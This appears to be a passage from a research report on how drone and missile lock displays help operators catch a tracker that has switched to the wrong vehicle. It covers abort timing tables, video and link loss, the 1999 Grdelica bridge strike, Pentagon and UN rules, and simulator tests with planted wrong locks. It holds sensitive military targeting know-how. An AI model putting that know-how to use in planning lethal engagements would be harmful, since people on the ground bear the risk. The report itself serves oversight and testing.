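A false-alarm rate is useful only if it covers a whole engagement. A 30-second engagement at 30 frames per second gives the alarm 900 chances to sound falsely. If errors in different frames were independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of engagements would allow only about one false alarm in 17,500 frames, and a rate of 1% per frame would mean a false alarm in practically every engagement. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the problem less extreme, but testers still can't judge an alarm without knowing what period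 its false-alarm rate covers.

### Letting the operator compare

Software can give the operator better evidence instead of trying to recognise a switch itself. For example, it could show a picture of the designated object beside the live one, so that the operator can compare the vans' roof racks or wheels without relying on memory.

The stored picture must come from the operator's designation or last confirmation, and the display should label it clearly as old. If the software keeps replacing it with the newest image, it will show the wrong van soon after the tracker switches to that van, and will appear to confirm the error. But an old picture becomes less useful as the angle changes, so a second picture from just before the van went behind the tree would help if the tracker was still on the right van then. Stanard and colleagues suggest alerting the operator when a change of angle or light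 alters the object's appearance, so that the operator can watch the change and stay familiar with it.

Operators who can compare pictures side by side don't have to rely on memory, but they can still make mistakes. When David White and colleagues tested Australian passport officers in 2014, the officers wrongly accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. That figure doesn't transfer to vehicles, but it shows that trained people can fail at matching even when they can see both at once. A coarse picture may also show no difference between two identical vans.

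A trail of the track's path lets an operator see a jump they missed while looking at a map. If the gate jumps between vans 15 metres apart, the trail keeps a 15-metre sideways or backward step. The Air Force prototype also colours the trail by past confidence, so a red section behind a tree remains visible after the gate turns green. The software has to align each frame with the ground to draw the trail accurately, which may fail when the picture is blurred or the camera turns quickly. If the gate drifts slowly between vehicles side by side, the trail may hardly bend.

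Stanard and colleagues demonstrated the trail on recorded video but did not report testing whether it helped operators. Research on other monitoring displays is mixed. St. John, Smallman and Manes found in 2005 that an explicit list of changes helped people catch up after an interruption, while instant replay did not. In the frigate experiment by Vallières and colleagues, a table of changes produced no significant improvement. Both experiments tested lists, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a trail on the video would help.

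The display can also prompt the operator to confirm the target after a gap in tracking. This forces a decision when the tracker is most likely to have switched targets, and it can work even if the confidence score is high. DJI's low-confidence state leads to a prompt only when the match is poor, so a close match to the wrong van might not trigger one. MIL-STD-1472 requires users to acknowledge entries with potentially destructive consequences before the system carries them out, but it doesn't clearly require a new confirmation when a tracker reacquires a target by itself, because the operator has made no new entry.

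Operators would soon answer frequent requests out of habit. A van travelling at 10 metres per second along a road with a tree every 50 metres would trigger a request every five seconds. The software could show a request, along with the stored picture, only when another vehicle had been close enough during the gap to take the target's place. This would let operators focus on ambiguous cases, but the tracker might miss the other vehicle if it was also behind the tree.

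## Is there time to notice a wrong lock and stop?

A warning or a second look helps only if the operator still has time to act on it. Suppose a drone is closing on a van at 25 metres per second, and its track switches to the neighbouring van when the drone is 150 metres away. The drone will hit that van in 6 seconds unless the operator stops it.

| Step | Time taken | Time left | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
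| The track switches | – | 6.0 s | 150 m |
| The picture reaches the operator | 0.2 s | 5.8 s | 145 m |
| The operator notices the switch | 2.5 s | 3.3 s | 83 m |
| The operator decides to abort | 1.0 s | 2.3 s | 58 m |
| The command reaches the drone | 0.2 s | 2.1 s | 53 m |

The drone then has about 2 seconds to turn away. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, it moves about 10 metres to the side in that time and misses the van. With only 1 second left, it would move 2.5 metres and might still hit the van.

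### How realistic are these times?

The radio delays may be shorter than in the example. *Embodied Flight with a Drone*, a 2017 study of immersive drone control, measured a delay of 48 milliseconds for a camera and video goggles. The fastest command radio in its comparison took 56.5 milliseconds to deliver a command and return the drone's reply. These delays total about 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.4 in the example, so similar equipment would save the operator 0.3 seconds, or about 7 metres of flight. Links that pass through a satellite or a second aircraft can take longer.

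The operator accounts for 3.5 of the 3.9 seconds. People can react much faster when they know what to do. *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (2021) found that the steering commands of 21 experienced pilots followed their eye movements by an average of 220 milliseconds. But these pilots were looking ahead to the next obstacle on a course, whereas an operator has to recognise an unexpected error.

Durlach and Chen's map experiment is a better guide to how long noticing takes. People took an average of 2.4 seconds to notice the easier changes of vehicle symbol and 3.5 seconds to notice the hardest. An operator who needed 3.5 seconds would leave the drone 1.1 seconds to turn, enough to move 3 metres sideways. The averages exclude changes that people never noticed. The one second allowed for deciding is an assumption, and an operator who has to consult a commander would need far longer.

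The Underdog test showed that a late abort can work mechanically. But the pilot had planned to spare the SUV, so he didn't have to notice an error or decide whether to abort.

### When a correct warning comes too late

Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's use of military AI, told Breaking Defense (2025) that after a person selects the target, the software flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. The table shows the time left to turn away after the same 3.9 seconds, depending on the speed and the distance at which the track switches. The two higher speeds are roughly those of a fast small multicopter and a diving Hornet. The last column assumes the drone needs 2 seconds to turn.

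| Speed | Switch at 100 m | At 150 m | At 400 m | At 1,000 m | Last distance at which the operator can correct a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 2.8 s | 6.1 s | 22.8 s | 62.8 s | 89 m |
| 25 m/s | 0.1 s | 2.1 s | 12.1 s | 36.1 s | 148 m |
| 31 m/s | None | 0.9 s | 9.0 s | 28.4 s | 183 m |
| 56 m/s | None | None | 3.2 s | 14.0 s | 330 m |

An alarm could shorten the time to notice from 2.5 seconds to perhaps 0.5. At 25 metres per second, the operator could then correct a switch that happened as close as 98 metres from the target. If the alarm first waited for a full second of low confidence, as the Air Force prototype does, the switch would have to happen at least 123 metres away. An alarm that sounded at 60 metres would be too late even if it were correct, because the abort command would reach the drone half a second before impact and the drone would move only about 60 centimetres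 to the side.

The operator's best view of the target also tends to come too late. With the wide-angle drone camera described earlier, an operator has even odds of identifying a tank at about 200 metres. At 25 metres per second, the operator then has about 2 seconds in which the picture is good enough and a normal reaction can still stop the attack. At 56 metres per second, the last chance to react passes at 330 metres, before the operator has even odds of recognising the tank as a tank. A lens with a narrower field of view would help the operator more than a faster radio would.

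Locking on from farther away gives the operator more time. The New York Times reported that Underdog's range for automatic attack grew from 400 to 2,000 metres. At 31 metres per second, that lengthens the automatic flight from 13 seconds to 65. But a longer flight also makes it more likely that the track will switch or the link will fail.

### What the operator sees before impact

| | Missile with no link after launch | Drone whose picture fails near the ground | Weapon with a picture until impact |
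|---|---|---|---|
| On the screen | The launcher's own view, if the gunner keeps looking | Live video, then interference, a black screen or a frozen frame | Live video |
| A late track switch | Not shown | Shown only if it happens before the picture fails | Shown |
| Stopping the attack | Not possible | Possible while commands get through | Possible until too little time remains |

A Javelin takes 14 seconds to fly 2,000 metres, more than twice as long as the drone takes to cover its last 150 metres, but the gunner can't correct the lock during the flight.

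An operator can lose a drone's picture when the drone descends behind trees, buildings or hills that block the radio signal. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine’s FPV Drones* notes that jammers on the targeted vehicles can have the same effect.

If both the video and the command link fail at 100 metres, the operator can see nothing after that point, and the abort command has to arrive before it. At 25 metres per second, the operator can then correct a switch only if it happens at least 198 metres from the target, instead of 148.

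The video and control links don't always fail together. A Russian drone operator with the call sign Mirazh told the state broadcaster Vesti in August 2026 that the picture disappears first and control afterwards. For a short time, an operator could still abort but would have no new picture to base the decision on.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. The screen repeatedly showed "RXLOSS", a warning of a lost control signal, while the interceptors were still receiving video. Later, a menu indicated that the drone was waiting for the pilot to confirm a target, and about six seconds after that the message changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". If the command link fails at that point, the pilot might watch the drone attack the wrong vehicle without being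 able to stop it.

An operator could briefly mistake a frozen frame for live video, especially when the drone is far from the target. If the drone is closing at 25 metres per second, a vehicle 150 metres away should look 20% larger after one second, but a vehicle 1,000 metres away should look less than 3% larger. A stabilised close-up makes a freeze harder to notice because it removes the shaking that operators expect in live video. The ground station may also keep updating a clock or battery reading over the frozen picture, which makes the whole screen look live.

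The risk depends partly on the video equipment. An analogue picture usually turns to noise as the signal weakens, while a digital receiver may hold the last complete frame. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent, for *AI drones in Ukraine*, that the footage Ukraine had collected came mostly from cheap analogue cameras. Freezing may become more common as digital video replaces analogue. A counter showing the age of the last frame would make a freeze obvious if the ground station draws it separately from the video.

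Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable can often send a picture until impact, because neither jamming nor low altitude interrupts the signal. A soldier who prepares such drones told the Pulitzer Center that a pilot flew one into a pipe, where a radio-controlled drone couldn't go, and saw two Russian soldiers inside. A dirty connector can still cut off the video or control. Even when the picture is clear, a drone flying at 25 metres per second needs the same 2 seconds to turn away, so the operator may see a mistake and still be unable to prevent it.

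### The train on the Grdelica bridge

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge in Serbia's Grdelica gorge and hit a passenger train twice. Human Rights Watch (2000) reported that 20 civilians were killed. US officials said the weapon was an AGM-130, according to Amnesty International's *NATO/Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000). Satellite signals guide the AGM-130 at first, and when it is near the target, a crew member can steer it using the picture from its camera.

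General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, said the next day that the pilot had been staring at the aim point on a screen about 5 inches across. With less than a second to go, the pilot saw the train as a flash of movement. Clark said the pilot could no longer divert the weapon because "it was locked, it was going into the target".

A committee reviewing the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal examined frames from the video. The crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout, and the train came into view only after launch. A few seconds before impact, the aim point dropped by a couple of feet. The committee concluded that the operator was aiming at the bridge and did not recognise the train's arrival in time. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who submitted a technical report on the attack, believed the operator targeted the train intentionally.

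If the committee was right, the weapon was locked onto what the operator had chosen. The error arose because something had since moved onto the bridge, which no confidence score or track-switch alarm would have detected. The small correction to the aim point suggests that the operator was watching closely, but concentrating on the spot to hit instead of the track leading to it.

The time available is in dispute because NATO showed the video too fast. CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* reported that it ran at nearly three times normal speed. A Pentagon spokesman blamed the transfer from the cockpit recording to a computer, and a NATO spokesman blamed the software that analysts used. NATO's Jamie Shea told Amnesty International that analysts sped up tapes to get through them. NATO discovered the problem in October 1999, but the public learned of it only the following January, from the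 German newspaper Frankfurter Rundschau.

In the newspaper's calculation, which the World Socialist Web Site (2000) quotes, the tape shows 2.3 seconds between the train coming clearly into view and the impact, which would mean the train was travelling at 300 kilometres per hour. If it was really travelling at 100, the operator had 6.9 seconds. The newspaper considered even 100 too fast for a Serbian train and later estimated that the tape ran 4.7 times too fast, which would mean the operator had almost 11 seconds. The committee thought that even on Wenz's estimate the operator probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds.

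The difference matters because the drone operator in the earlier example needs 3.9 seconds before the aircraft starts to turn, so 2.3 seconds would be too short to abort. With 6.9 seconds, 3 would remain. Moving the impact point 30 metres sideways in that time would take an acceleration of about 6.7 metres per second squared. At the corrected speed, an abort may therefore have been possible, though it is unclear whether the AGM-130 could make that turn safely so close to the ground. A senior air commander also told reporters that distractions in the cockpit might have drawn the pilot's eye from the screen, according to The Independent's *War in the Balkans*.

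Reaction time doesn't explain the decision to launch the second weapon. By Clark's account, the pilot knew that the first had hit the train before circling back to attack the other end of the bridge. Smoke and cloud covered the target, and the train had slid forward into the new aim point. Amnesty International argued that the crew should have stopped the attack. The committee was divided over whether the second launch was reckless, but recommended against investigating either strike.

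### Is a late abort worth having?

A late abort is the only remedy for some errors. At Grdelica, the train wasn't yet in view before launch, so no check of the display at that point could have revealed it. When a drone flying at 25 metres per second switches its lock to a different van 400 metres away, the operator has 16 seconds before impact, which is ample time to abort if they notice the switch.

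Automatic guidance is most useful when the link is failing. In *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*, Militarnyi reports that a Ukrainian drone commander known as Magyar called lost communication the main cause of drone failure. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed hits rising from 20% to 80%. Although this figure comes from a manufacturer and a single unit, it helps explain why armies want drones to continue without a link. A drone that aborted whenever its link failed would protect against errors the operator couldn't see, but it would lose much of this benefit, and an enemy could stop it with a jammer.

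More time also doesn't help an operator who isn't looking for a reason to stop. Bellini (2026), in *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds to look his target in the eye*, describes an attack on a young civilian in eastern Ukraine. Russian military channels celebrated it as the elimination of enemy forces until independent monitors identified the victim as a civilian. The pilot had 15 seconds of video and didn't abort, either because he mistook the victim for a soldier or because he didn't care.

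Checking the target before the attack begins avoids part of this problem. A multicopter can hover while its operator compares the vehicle in the gate with the one they chose, although an extra 5 seconds uses some battery power and may lose them the chance to strike. Once the drone is closing at 25 metres per second, it travels 125 metres in that time.

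## What do weapons rules require of these displays, and how can they be tested?

American policy on autonomy in weapons covers operator displays in a few short clauses. The clauses don't specify what a lock indicator must show or how many wrong locks an operator may miss, so the people who buy and test the weapons have to decide both.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, sets three requirements for the displays and controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so that operators can make informed decisions about engaging targets.

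| Requirement | Possible meaning for a lock display |
|---|---|
| Trained operators can readily understand it, for example because it clearly shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's | The screen shows whether the weapon is waiting for a command or will attack by itself |
| It provides transparent feedback on system status | The screen shows whether the tracker is following something, and perhaps whether it is coasting |
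| It provides clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | The operator knows how to release a lock or abort an attack |

The first version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required "traceable" feedback on system status, which the 2023 version changed to "transparent" feedback. A log that investigators read after an attack could count as traceable, while "transparent" suggests something the operator can see at the time. The 2023 glossary defines neither word. The 2023 version also requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre (2023), a think-tank researcher who annotated the directive, links this addition to deep learning, which many current trackers use and whose results are often hard to explain.

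The 2023 version was probably still current in July 2026, when Just Security published a call to update the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons.

### Weapons that pursue a target the operator chose

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by the targets it is meant to engage, so a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous even if its track switches to a van beside the intended target. The directive calls the resulting strike an "unintended engagement".

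The operator may also select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" doesn't count as a specific group. If the tracker moves from one tank in the selected formation to another, the weapon still hits something the operator selected, so testers need to know exactly what the operator selected before they can score a track switch as an error.

For missiles that lock on after launch, the directive relies more on procedures than on displays. Crews are supposed to maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the area the seeker searches when it switches on. A gunner firing at a lone tank in open desert can do this without seeing a gate, but the same procedure may fail on a busy road.

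Before most new autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must verify that operators can readily understand the display and that it gives transparent feedback. Purely semi-autonomous weapons must meet the same display requirements but don't need this review.

Some weapons with track gates may fall outside the directive, which exempts munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones. The exemption probably covers the TOW when the gunner steers it by hand, but it is less clear whether it applies when the launcher's computer tracks the target.

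### Is "tracking" enough?

A display with only two states, "tracking" and "inactive", and a button that starts or aborts an attack would arguably comply with the directive. "Tracking" accurately describes the system's status, trained operators know what it means, and they have a way to stop the attack. The directive doesn't list states that a display must show. It also requires the armed services to train operators in a system's limitations, so an instructor could explain that "tracking" doesn't confirm the target's identity.

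One argument against displaying "tracking" when the tracker is only predicting a target's position is that the requirements are meant to help operators make informed decisions about targets. If a van is behind a tree, an operator who sees "tracking" doesn't know that its position is only a prediction, which affects that decision. The glossary also defines an "operating state" as a variable that reflects the status of the system. If the software has a separate state for coasting, that state is part of the system's status, and a display that hides it is hard to call transparent.

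The stricter reading is more convincing for coasting and for a lost target, because the tracker has the information and the operator needs it. It doesn't help with a track switch, which the tracker doesn't detect. Another clause requires a weapon to end the engagement or request more operator input if it can't stay within its intended limits, such as those on time and area. A designer could cite this clause to justify requiring a new confirmation after a long gap in tracking. But a tracker that has switched to another van on the same road before time runs out would still appear to be within those limits.

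### What the UN talks have produced

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts met in Geneva to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The 18 December version of its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) has one line on displays. States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", along with instructions and training, to promote human responsibility and reduce the risk of unintended engagements. The text also calls for realistic simulations in testing, a way to deactivate or neutralise weapons, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It has no clause on status feedback like the Pentagon's.

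In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the draft's paragraph on interfaces and training because such measures help users understand how a system works. On 3 September 2026, the chair of the expert group explained a change to another paragraph, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). States would have to ensure only that a system can be understood, and no longer that it is understood. This standard is much easier for a lock display to meet. Understanding is hard to guarantee because a gunner who explains every symbol correctly in a classroom may still misread one with six seconds left.

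The group adopted its report the next day. The report covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life "without intervention by a human being operating the system", according to the paragraph quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that coverage depends on what a weapon is capable of doing, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. A missile that can only follow the patch its operator designated is therefore probably not covered. A drone that can find and attack a type of vehicle by itself is probably covered, even if its unit always leaves the choice to the operator, as the Azov corps says it does.

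Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that separate sensors and processors could also fall under the wording if they can contribute to an autonomous weapon's targeting. That might include a detection app that draws boxes on an operator's screen.

On 21 November 2026, the countries in the UN convention on conventional weapons decided to keep working on rules for two more years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but didn't commit to making it binding. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but members decide by consensus, so any country can block a proposal. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

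UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives displays a larger role than the draft text does. Its study of human-machine interfaces in autonomous weapons (UNIDIR, 2022) describes three ways to control these weapons: limiting the weapon, limiting where it operates, and having people interact with it during use. The third depends on the interface, which operators use to follow the situation, monitor the weapon and, if necessary, override it. If the display doesn't change when the seeker switches tracks, operators can still override the weapon but can't tell from the display that they may need to.

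Later work deals with how to apply such principles. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a UNIDIR field manual that poses legal questions about realistic scenarios, and a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report on buying military AI. When armed forces buy a system, they specify how people and machines will interact, and they could also require a minimum score in a test of wrong locks.

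### Planting wrong locks

Both the directive and the UN drafts call for realistic testing. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges states to keep a requirement for tests in "realistic and variable" environments. Tests of a lock display should include similar vehicles close together, trees and bridges that hide them, and poor video.

Wrong locks may happen too rarely on their own to give testers a useful count, so testers can plant them in a simulator that uses the weapon's real display. The simulator can show footage of an exercise in which every vehicle carries a satellite tracker, so that testers know which van is which. In some runs, the software places the gate on a neighbouring van right after the operator designates the correct one. In others, it moves the gate later, in a jump, in a slow drift or while an obstacle hides the van.

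The planted errors should copy the tracker's real failures as closely as possible. If a gate slides too smoothly, people could learn to recognise that unrealistic movement instead of a track switch. If the real camera turns to follow its target, the simulated one must too, which is difficult with recorded video and easier with computer-generated scenes.

The participants should be trained operators of the weapon and should do their usual work during the test, such as answering the radio, reading a map and flying the drone, because people miss more changes when they are busy. They respond to a wrong track with the control they would use in combat. After each run, they pick out the vehicle that was in the gate at the end, so the testers can distinguish someone who missed a switch from someone who noticed it and let the attack continue.

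Some test runs could have the right vehicle in the gate but include a reason not to attack it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. Testers should score these runs separately, since the lock is correct and the operator has to notice the reason not to attack.

Surprise is the hardest condition to reproduce in a test. If a quarter of the runs contain a wrong track, operators will look for one every time. Testers can partly fix this by planting a single unannounced track switch in each operator's routine training. If 24 of 40 operators notice it, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 74%. Testers can compare this result with the longer test to see how much expecting a wrong track helped operators notice it.

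### Five measures

The first three measures come from signal detection theory, which treats how well people can tell two situations apart and how willing they are to raise an alarm separately. Here, a "hit" means that the operator catches a wrong track, not that a weapon strikes its target.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of wrong tracks that the operator reports |
| False-alarm rate | Share of correct tracks that the operator reports as wrong |
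| Sensitivity, d′ | z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) |
| Time to detection | Time from the start of the error to the operator's response |
| Share stopped in time | Share of all wrong tracks that the operator reports early enough to prevent the strike |

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means operators report wrong and correct tracks equally often and so can't tell them apart.

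Suppose drone operators complete 400 simulated engagements with each of two displays. Display A shows only "tracking", and display B also shows "reacquired" after any gap. In 100 of the engagements, the track switches to another van when the drone is 150 metres away and closing at 25 metres per second. The delays and turning time from the earlier example leave the operator 2.6 seconds to notice the switch.

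| Result | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tracks caught | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False alarms | 15 of 300 (5%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| d′ | 0.25 + 1.64 = 1.90 | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 |
| Median time to detection, when caught | 2.2 s | 1.6 s |
| Stopped in time | 36 of 100 | 62 of 100 |

Display B has a clearly higher hit rate, but its d′ is slightly lower, by an amount that could easily be chance with this number of runs. The extra mark made operators more suspicious, so they caught more switches without getting better at telling the vans apart. Because they also became suspicious sooner, they stopped many more of the wrong attacks in time.

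If switches happen in 2% of real engagements, as in the earlier alarm example, and operators behave as they did in the test, 10,000 engagements would include 200 switches. Operators would stop 72 of them in time with display A and 124 with display B. They would also interrupt 490 correct attacks with display A and 1,960 with display B. For each additional wrong attack they stopped with display B, they would interrupt about 28 more correct ones. Many commanders would accept the extra interruptions if each meant hovering for a few seconds, but they might not if it usually meant losing the target.

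The directive's goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective, but it gives no figure, so it doesn't settle this trade-off.

The hit rate also depends on which switches the testers plant. Suppose the 100 switches with display A consisted of 30 jumps, 30 slow drifts and 40 switches behind an obstacle, and operators caught 28, 18 and 14 of them. With 70 jumps and 15 of each other kind, the same operators would have caught about 80. A manufacturer could raise the score by 20 percentage points this way without changing the display. Testers can prevent this by reporting the hit rate for each kind of switch separately.

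### What published operational tests measure

Published weapons tests usually measure something other than the display. DOT&E rates the Javelin on effectiveness, lethality, suitability and survivability. A test of its display could contribute to the effectiveness or suitability rating, but the published ratings have no separate score for locks on the wrong target.

| Usual measure | What it shows | How it can overlook a wrong lock |
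|---|---|---|
| Hits on targets | Whether the missile or drone reaches a target | The range may have only one vehicle, or the scorers may count any vehicle |
| Reliability | How often the equipment works | A tracker that smoothly follows the wrong van is working |
| Ease of use | Whether operators like the display and find it clear | They can't report errors they didn't notice |

Live firing also produces too few cases. If the track switches in 2% of engagements, there is about a 67% chance that 20 test shots will include no switch. Even if none of the 20 shots hits the wrong object, the true rate of wrong hits could still be as high as about 14%. More shots would help, but each one uses up a missile, and testers can't safely place an occupied vehicle beside the target to see whether the seeker locks onto it instead.

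The infrared Maverick trials came closer by scoring target validity separately from lock, but those scores still combined the effects of the pilot's judgement, the picture and the seeker. The trials couldn't measure how many wrong locks a pilot would have caught, because the testers didn't create any on purpose.

Questionnaires can measure a display's clarity more carefully than a general question about whether soldiers like it. In a study by TNO (2023), a Dutch research organisation, 99 people rated six displays for driver-assistance systems, some of them deliberately unclear. Nine of the 15 questions distinguished well between clear and unclear displays, and the answers reflected both how well people perceived the information and how well they understood it. A similar questionnaire could reveal that gunners take "tracking" to mean that the seeker has the right target, but not whether they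 would notice if the seeker switched to another one.

The Javelin upgrade is a chance to add such a test. DOT&E wants the Army to plan joint trials of the new launch unit and the G-model missile, whose new seeker will produce the image gunners use to lock on. The Army already had testers simulate cyberattacks on the launch unit in July and August 2025, so there is precedent for deliberately disrupting the equipment. It is also developing a new basic skills trainer. If the trainer's software could move the gates to a neighbouring vehicle, gunners could face hundreds of wrong locks without firing a missile, and "in time" would have to mean before launch.
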